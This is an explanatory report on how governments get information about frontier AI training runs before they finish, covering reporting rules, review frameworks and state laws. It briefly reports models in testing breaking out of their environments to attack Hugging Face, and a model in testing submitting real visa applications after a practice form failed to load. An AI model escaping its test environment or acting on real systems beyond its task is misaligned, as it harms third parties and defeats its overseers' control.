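# Government reporting and outside visibility into frontier AI training runs while they are in progress

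## What happens during a frontier training run, and who can see it?

A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the largest scale of its time. It starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. It ends with post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. The process takes months. For most of that time, only the developer knows how capable the model is becoming, and often no one else knows that a run is under way.

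A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs, and governments have since adopted or debated several other ways to get information about runs in progress. "Mid-run visibility" means any information that a party outside the developer gets about a model before its training ends. The main reason to want it is lead time, the time between a government learning of a danger and when the model could first cause harm. A government that first hears of a dangerous model on the day of its release has no lead time, and arguably the model could have caused harm even earlier, because developers use new models internally before releasing them.

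### From reserved chips to release

Before a run starts, the developer has to secure tens of thousands of specialized chips, or more, in a data center that it owns or rents from a cloud provider. Meanwhile, its researchers test ideas on smaller models. This preparation is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what companies pay for before the final run: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and whole models they never release.

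*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a university group in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually full public record of what comes next. It documents the training of six models, and the team also published the data, the logs and many intermediate versions. The largest model is small by commercial standards, but the order of events is instructive. The team used small experiments to decide how fast the big model should learn, and used benchmark scores to predict which mixture of data would suit it. It therefore began the main run with definite expectations to compare the results against, which an outsider would not have.

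Pretraining then repeats one step many times. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the correct one. The K2 flagship processed about 34 million tokens per step over 450,000 steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives roughly 2 × 10^24 for the K2 flagship.

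This stage varies a good deal in length. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Runs have lengthened over the years, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, projected that frontier runs would reach about nine months around 2027 if the trend held. It sees economic reasons not to go beyond that length.

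Throughout, the developer watches the loss, the model's average prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", take the negative natural logarithm, and average the result over many tokens. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is:

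L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its own models as "log-perplexity", another name for this loss. overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for newer models. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the newer models more than about 45%.

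Loss values are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. The K2 flagship finished its main pretraining with a loss of 0.98, almost exactly GPT-3.5's figure, but the match is a coincidence because the K2 Team measured loss on its own training mixture, while OpenAI used code held out for testing. Partway through, the K2 Team switched to a new data mixture, and the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 within a hundred steps, even though the model's parameters carried over from the previous phase. A regulator who received the loss curve without a note about the data could easily have mistaken this rise for a serious failure.

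Hardware fails often at this scale, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment of training. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling training performance, illustrates the need for them with Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or about 1,800 over pretraining, and usually kept only every twentieth permanently. When the loss jumped, the team restarted from the latest checkpoint, and 40 times it had to go back to an earlier one. Checkpoints matter to governments because anyone with the file and the necessary chips, including a thief, can load it and test it like a finished model.

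Many developers now change the training data late in pretraining. The K2 Team calls this stage mid-training. The model still predicts the next token, but on longer documents, worked reasoning and transcripts of AI agents using tools. The team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for mid-training, an eighth of the amount it used before that stage. Some of the skills that worry governments may therefore start to form before post-training begins.

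Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcome, and the software adjusts the parameters to favor what succeeded. The K2 Team did this separately for five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, which produced five specialist models. It then merged them into one in a few minutes and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. The whole process took 13.3 days of computing. For the first third of that time, five models were in training, so an official who asked for "the current model" would have had to specify which one.

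Commercial developers probably spend longer on post-training. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its Astra models for two weeks (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). The pause was longer than K2's entire post-training.

Internal use overlaps with the earlier stages. Once a version is useful enough, staff write code and run experiments with it. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That a two-week wait counts as a concession suggests that such use normally starts sooner. Testing for dangerous abilities happens during the same weeks, and the tests themselves carry risk. Gangwar also mentions models that broke out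 of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models.

Release, when outsiders other than testers get the model, can follow quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, explained the Astra pause. By September 14, 27 days later, a customer was already describing its work with GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*.

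### An invented run, for reference

Real developers rarely publish their dates, so an invented run has to serve for comparing reporting rules and inspection schemes. Call it the example run. It uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% utilization, meaning that the chips do useful work at 40% of their peak on average. In a day of 86,400 seconds that makes:

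100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

One day of the example run thus uses more compute than the whole pretraining of the K2 flagship. The assumed hardware is realistic. TechSpot quotes Elon Musk as saying that his company xAI was running 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are faster than those assumed here, at a single site.

| Day | Date (non-leap year) | Event in the example run |
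|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 20 | Pretraining begins |
| about 29 | February 18 | Training compute passes 10^26 operations |
| 100 | April 30 | Pretraining ends, at about 3.5 × 10^26 operations; post-training begins |
| 130 | May 30 | Internal use begins |
| 160 | June 29 | Post-training ends |
| 190 | July 29 | Release |

The 100-day pretraining period is based on GPT-4, and the month between the end of post-training and release is close to what the Astra dates suggest. Internal use starts during post-training, 60 days before release. That gap matters because a warning on day 140 is early for harms that require the public to have the model, but late for harms that don't.

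### What an outsider could learn

Some kinds of information about an unfinished model reveal far more than others. The table lists them from least to most revealing and shows who holds each kind by default, before any law or voluntary agreement causes it to be shared. The developer has no column because it holds all of the information.

| Kind of information | Cloud provider | Chip supplier | Government | Public |
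|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a run exists | Can usually infer it | Knows only its deliveries | No | No |
| Its size | Roughly | A ceiling, from chips delivered | No | Rough estimates |
| Its loss curve | No | No | No | No |
| The developer's own test results | No | No | No | What the developer publishes |
| The ability to query a checkpoint | May store the files, without the right to run them | No | No | No |
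| Access to staff and logs | Its own equipment logs | No | No | No |

Without legal powers or agreements, a government knows roughly as much about a training run as a newspaper reader does, which is why reporting duties exist. When a developer owns its data centers, there is also no outside cloud provider that can see the run.

Even the existence of a run is hard to establish from outside. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction and capacity of large AI data centers. Such work is a useful check on what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found announcements that did not match the activity visible at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. But images and permits do not show what the chips inside are doing, and Epoch AI notes that the same sites may run experiments,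 train models or serve customers. The public knows that Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January because its chief executive chose to disclose it.

The company that hosts the chips is better placed to observe a run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied a 504-chip cluster during the pretraining of a language model and identified 523 checkpoint saves over 55 days from bursts of storage traffic, without opening any files. The host of the example run could presumably detect the same pattern. It would also know how many chips the run was using and for how long, which is most of what is needed to estimate compute, but it would learn nothing about what the model can do.

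The loss curve is the first item that gives information about the model itself, and developers guard it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post with OpenAI's figures, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) admits that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published them anyway, hoping that companies would adopt loss as a common yardstick for safety standards. Raschka called the disclosure rare. Inferring particular dangers from a given loss is harder, and depends on how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one.

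Governments want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and test results address this directly. On August 8, 2026, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) and reports from other outlets revealed that OpenAI had found its unreleased Astra model significantly more adept at cybersecurity tasks. Reinforcement learning was still unfinished, so the public was learning about a model still in training. But the disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI decided which tests to run, what to disclose and when, and outsiders could not tell whether it had withheld less convenient results.

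Querying a checkpoint removes part of that dependence, because the outsider picks the questions, but it doesn't show the run's history. In the first phase of training K2's flagship model, for example, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run then restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before engineers found a way past the problem. In that phase, 69% of the loss spikes occurred on branches of training that the team later discarded. Those spikes left no trace in the final model or its final loss curve. To learn what went wrong in a run and how the staff decided to respond, an outsider needs the logs and preferably access to the people who wrote them. The K2 logs are open to anyone, but the team published them with the finished models, after the run had ended.

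The current proposal for live access of this kind is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and he wants legislation to include them. During the example run, an embedded evaluator could have read the loss in February, tried a checkpoint in April and asked in May why the staff were about to start using the model. Whether anyone in government would have learned any of this depends on whom the evaluator is allowed to tell.

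## What did the 2023 US order and the 2024 proposed rule ask developers to report?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed US agencies on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One example was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

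A developer can't apply that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) therefore set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce could later replace this threshold.

Companies above the threshold had to report on three subjects. The first was "any ongoing or planned activities" in training, which included runs that had not finished or even started, along with the security measures that protected training from tampering. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the company guarded them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

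The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This included cloud providers that rented out chips but trained nothing themselves. Commerce also had to draft a rule that would make US cloud providers report foreign (but not American) customers who trained large models on their machines. The cloud providers' reports had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce had proposed such a rule by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

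### The legal basis and the January 2024 survey

A president generally needs authority from Congress to compel private companies to hand over information. Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that past administrations had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense, including a 1994 survey of the AI industry. The section also allows officials to inspect a company's records, premises and property and to take sworn testimony, but Commerce's plans for AI developers relied on written answers.

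Critics thought this stretched the law too far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the Act was an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes not directly linked to defense production. Bullock considered this a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal argument. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. A lawsuit would probably have had to come from an AI company, and none of the companies that commented on the later rule opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

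Commerce met the deadline on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, describes the aim as access to key information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

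The questions do not seem to be public, but later complaints about them hint at their content. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked Commerce to let companies answer some questions at greater length. Its comments suggest the survey covered scores on general benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the conditions under which a company would "pause" development or deployment, and the influence of outside evaluators over release decisions. If so, Commerce was already asking how developers would make decisions during a run. But the answers to a single survey go out of date quickly when companies start new runs every few months.

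### How the proposed rule would have worked

In September 2024, Commerce proposed to make the reporting regular. The work fell to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls and also surveys defense industries. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January survey as a pilot. The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It applied to any US company, organization or individual that was doing either of the following, or planned to do so within six months:

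- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines had network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

The first trigger kept the order's threshold and specified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, so companies could not halve their totals by counting the pair as one. "Training" included reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining. The proposal did not explain how to treat resumed training of an old model, including whether to add the new operations to the old total. Commerce planned a separate survey for biological models.

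The second trigger differed from the order's version, which counted only machines in a single data center and set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second. The example run's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second, so one more chip would have put the cluster over the threshold. The government would therefore have learned from a cluster report that a company could carry out a reportable run within about a month, even if the company had not yet decided to.

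Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It noted that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was mainly meant for future models.

Companies would have emailed the bureau a notification on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the reportable activities they planned for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If the bureau found a submission incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time a correction fell short. It would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification, although it could have asked for more time.

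After notifying the bureau once, a company would have had to report in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had no reportable activities. A single large run would thus have kept a developer in contact with the government for about two years. A company that ignored these duties risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison sentence of up to a year for those responsible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). Even the maximum fine is negligible compared with the cost of a frontier run.

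The bureau's questions had to address four topics:

1. ongoing or planned training, and the physical and digital security of the training process
2. who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them
3. the red-team results of "any developed dual-use foundation model", and the company's response to them
4. other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

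The bureau could also have asked about other things. Bullock called its proposed powers "extremely broad and flexible", and they probably would have allowed it to request a loss curve or the results of tests on a half-trained model, but it would have had to ask for these specifically. The reporting topic on red-team results covered developed models, which most naturally means models that have finished training, and nothing in the proposal required companies to hand over checkpoints or let officials query them. The government could count on learning that a run existed, roughly how large it was, and eventually what the developer's own tests had found.

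Commerce's stated reasons for the rule help explain this design. Because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, the department had to justify it in terms of national defense, and gave four arguments. Military suppliers would need advanced models to remain competitive, so the government had to know which US companies could build them. Unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military equipment. Attackers might disable or manipulate models the government relied on. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might also use the models, for example to develop weapons.

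Only the last of these is about what a new model might enable people to do. The first three require a good inventory of the industry, and a quarterly questionnaire is a sensible way to maintain it. The questionnaire is less suited to catching a dangerous capability that appears between two reporting dates.

### The example run on the rule's calendar

If the rule had been in force for the example run, which starts on January 20, how early the government heard of the run would have depended on when the developer planned it. The table assumes that the bureau sends its questions on the day it receives the notification, and that the developer takes the full 30 days to answer.

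| When the developer plans the run | First notice | Answers due | State of the run when the answers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 15 | October 15, 97 days before the start | November 14 | 67 days before the start |
| Between October 16 and January 15 | January 15, 5 days before the start | February 14 (day 25) | A quarter of the way through pretraining, just below 10^26 operations |
| After January 15 | April 15 (day 85) | May 15 (day 115) | Pretraining ended 15 days ago; internal use starts in 15 days |

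These are best cases, since the proposal set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions or read the answers. In the last row, one round of corrections would have taken until May 29, the day before internal use begins. A request for clarification after that would have delayed the final answers until June 5.

The first row is the most likely for a very large run, because preparations take months. A company in the middle of them in October would find it hard to claim that it had no plans for January.

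Developers could still give late notice. A developer that already owns a large cluster can quickly move chips from one job to another. Staff might also plan a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, see good results, and extend it past the threshold. As clusters grow, 10^26 operations becomes a smaller commitment. If the developer in the example had stopped as soon as it passed the threshold on February 18, the government might have first heard of the run eight weeks after it ended.

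Early notice comes before there is a finished model, so the answers of November 14 could cover plans and security measures but no test results. Post-training ends on June 29, so the developer would probably report its tests of the finished model after the July 15 notification. Those answers are due on August 14, 16 days after release. The proposal did not require the developer to wait for the bureau before releasing the model. The government could therefore have known about the run for nine months and still received the most important results after release.

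### What the commenters wanted to change

Commerce invited comments until October 11, 2024, and asked in particular about reporting frequency, thresholds, and the handling of sensitive data. Companies wanted fewer reports, while safety groups wanted faster ones.

The companies objected to the amount of work required. Commerce had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought this was too low because each report would need contributions from lawyers and from the people who manage chips, develop models, run red-team tests and forecast customer demand. It asked for annual reports. Two technology trade groups, SIIA and CCIA (2024), would have accepted reports every six months, but CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer the bureau's questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked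 for semi-annual reports and more time.

Commerce had defended the quarterly schedule, saying it would provide timely information while giving companies regular dates to plan around. Less frequent reports could have delayed notice of the example run. If reports were due every April and October, a developer that planned the run by mid-October would still have given 97 days' notice. But with reports due every January and July, a developer that decided on the run on January 16 could have waited until July 15, two weeks before release, to report it. Annual reports would be much worse. If they covered only the next six months, they would omit half the year's planned runs, and each of those could be nearly over by the next report.

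Several safety groups worried that even three months was too long. The Future of Life Institute proposed in its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), that developers report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. IAPS, a policy institute, recommended in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the bureau be able to request reports outside the schedule.

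*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth organization Encode Justice, was more specific about when the bureau should have that power. The group proposed the two weeks before or after a large new run and the two weeks before a release. It cited press reports that one leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after its release. Under the quarterly schedule, the government might not have learned of this for two and a half months. In the example run, the pre-release window opens on July 15, so officials could at least have asked for the final test results before the public got the model.

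Reports triggered by a discovery are better suited to danger that emerges mid-run, but the trigger is hard to word. Chaudhry's version covered capabilities that nobody could reasonably have expected from the planned training, so a developer that had correctly predicted a dangerous skill would not have had to report it urgently when it appeared. The Palisade version avoids this problem because it depends on the size and consequences of the improvement. Both would have relied on the developer to test its unfinished model often enough to notice.

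The trade groups mostly asked for clarity on the thresholds. SIIA and CCIA noted that companies count operations differently, and both recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. CCIA also complained that the definition of a training run was too vague and wanted a list of exempt activities. Encode Justice accepted compute as probably the best available proxy for risk but wanted Commerce to revise the thresholds twice a year, since later developers might match today's models with far fewer operations.

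The group also found a flaw in the lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose one model's training data is 60% biological sequences, and a second model trains on twice as much data, 40% of which is biological sequences. The second model trains on a third more biological data, but only the first is clearly trained "primarily" on it.

Some commenters objected that Commerce would depend too heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Chaudhry wanted raw red-team data, including the outliers that companies tend to leave out of averages, as well as anonymous profiles of the testers and a national registry of large collections of AI chips. Palisade Research proposed quarterly interviews with employees and a channel for reporting misleading statements by their employer. It also wanted companies to forecast when dangerous capabilities would arrive, which would have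 made the early notifications more useful.

The industry's most convincing complaint was about security. Commerce recognized that the reports would be extremely sensitive, yet it proposed that companies send their notifications by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little good once an intruder is in the inbox. It asked Commerce to store the reports in an isolated system. The trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Commerce had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

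However, a confidential report is of little use for safety if it never reaches anyone who can assess it. IAPS wanted the bureau to share important safety information with other organizations and perhaps to serve as a clearing house for it. According to Bullock, OpenAI, by contrast, asked the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI.

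### What became of the rule and the survey

In October 2024, Bullock expected Commerce to adopt an amended version of the proposed rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it. The copy that AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected in mid-November was still a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then and does not appear to have issued one since, so the proposed quarterly reporting schedule never took effect.

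Revoking the order did not make the survey answers public, because the Defense Production Act, rather than the order, kept them confidential. Commerce appears never to have disclosed how many companies replied, what they reported, or whether officials kept and used the data. As a result, the one mandatory federal collection that the order produced offers almost no public evidence of how well such reporting works.

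The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorize the reporting requirements explicitly. Without such a law, a new president could end the program alone. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, another president could also order a new survey of AI developers without waiting for legislation. The 2024 survey took less than three months to send.

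## What must developers tell governments about unfinished models today?

As of December 2026, no US law requires a developer to tell the federal government that it has started a frontier training run. The government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, most of which inform it only when a model is nearly finished. California requires regular reports on the risks of models that developers use internally. The European Union requires notice of large runs, often before they begin.

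### The federal review before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) says that a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, which are outside organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

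The order can apply to unfinished models in principle, because the question of whether a model is covered can come up at any point in training. Coverage depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold score for coverage and then decides whether a given model qualifies. A developer that asks early learns only how its model compares with the threshold at that time.

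The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. If the developer of the example run skips the trusted partners and releases its model to everyone on July 29, the government's access could start on June 29, the day post-training ends and 30 days after internal use began. If trusted partners were to get the model on July 15, a full 30-day review would have to start on June 15, two weeks before post-training ends. The developer could then hand over an unfinished version, shorten the review or delay the release.

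The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials went through the final version on August 4 with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Companies the White House did not invite could not find out what the framework contained.

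Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop*, they said it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from across the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible for the review.

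The same sources said officials had encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. That advice is secondhand and may not appear in the framework. If companies follow it, though, the order's phrase about models under development will matter little in practice. Waiting has advantages, because tests of a nearly finished model better reflect what the public will get and officials have fewer versions to examine. But the government then doesn't see the model during the months when changing its training would be easiest.

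The framework also excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. It reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict these models after their release. Yet early warning matters more for open models than for closed ones. If someone finds a problem after release, a company can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards, but it can't retrieve an open model from everyone who has copied it.

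Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its review provisions to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, notes that the order sets no penalty for companies that stay out. They might still do worse in competing for government contracts or early access to other companies' models. The government also has stronger tools. In June, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

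The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the scheme: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The criteria could exclude a model that would greatly help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking, because the order's classified test measures only cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. It recommends that federally funded research centers assess the tests.

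The framework is nearly the opposite of Commerce's 2024 proposal, which would have given officials early notice of training runs but no access to models. Officials can get access under the framework, but a company can train a model for months before contacting anyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies may also face questions about their training data, model design and red-team results. Their answers could tell officials some of what happened earlier in training, although most of the run would be over by then.

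Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements don't include every frontier developer, and they don't require either company to announce a training run.

### The September accord and the October demand for incident reports

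The main federal commitment that mentions training is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes it as a path toward self-regulation. The six companies behind it are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

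*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, looking for risks including cyber, biological and chemical ones. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

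The first layer clearly applies to a half-trained model, since a company can't monitor capabilities during training without testing checkpoints or something close to them. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers calls for sending results to the government. Directors could therefore learn much more about a run under the accord without officials learning anything new. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements.

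The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the companies and the administration agreed on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

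If the example run took place in 2027, the auditor would have been hired three weeks before pretraining began, and the minimum standards would be due on day 11. That is early enough for an auditor to follow almost the entire run. However, the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor hired in December could deliver a first assessment in August, after the model's release, without the company missing any published deadline.

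The government is more forceful in demanding incident reports. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was in testing at the time. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

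The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force Trump had just created, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish companies that ignored it. The statement cites no statute but refers to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the companies, presumably the September accord.

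This demand plainly covers unfinished models, because a model in testing prompted it. But it applies only after an incident has happened and the developer has noticed it. Anthropic reported the visa applications within about two weeks of discovering them in late September, but by then the first was some five months old. A test result can also be alarming without any incident. The statement does not define "incident", so OpenAI's discovery of Astra's cybersecurity skills would arguably not have triggered a report by itself.

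Officials are still working out the details. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120-day period for settling the government's approach ends on February 12, 2027. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A day later, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. At the end of November, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

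### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Intended compute also counts, so the developer of the example run would come under the law on January 20, before the run passed the threshold in February. The most demanding duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

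The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require them to announce a training run. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company protects unreleased parameters from theft, how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a limited set of routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must also report on each model when they release it.

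The provision closest to mid-run visibility covers internal use of models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Unlike most US rules, this one sets a deadline that doesn't depend on a release or an accident, so a company that kept a powerful model to itself for a year would still have to report on it.

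How early the summary arrives depends on the filing dates. If the developer in the example files at the end of each calendar quarter, the relevant summary is due on June 30, a month after internal use begins and 29 days before release. But if it files on May 29, the day before internal use begins, and has not yet completed its assessment, the next summary isn't due until August 29, a month after release.

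SB 53 also does not define internal use, so a developer might reasonably treat weeks of trying out checkpoints as testing. The duty covers "any assessment", so the state depends on the company's framework to determine when an assessment takes place. The office receives a summary, which may leave out the test scores that would let an official judge the company's conclusion. The office would probably learn nothing about pretraining, when staff are not yet using the model for their work.

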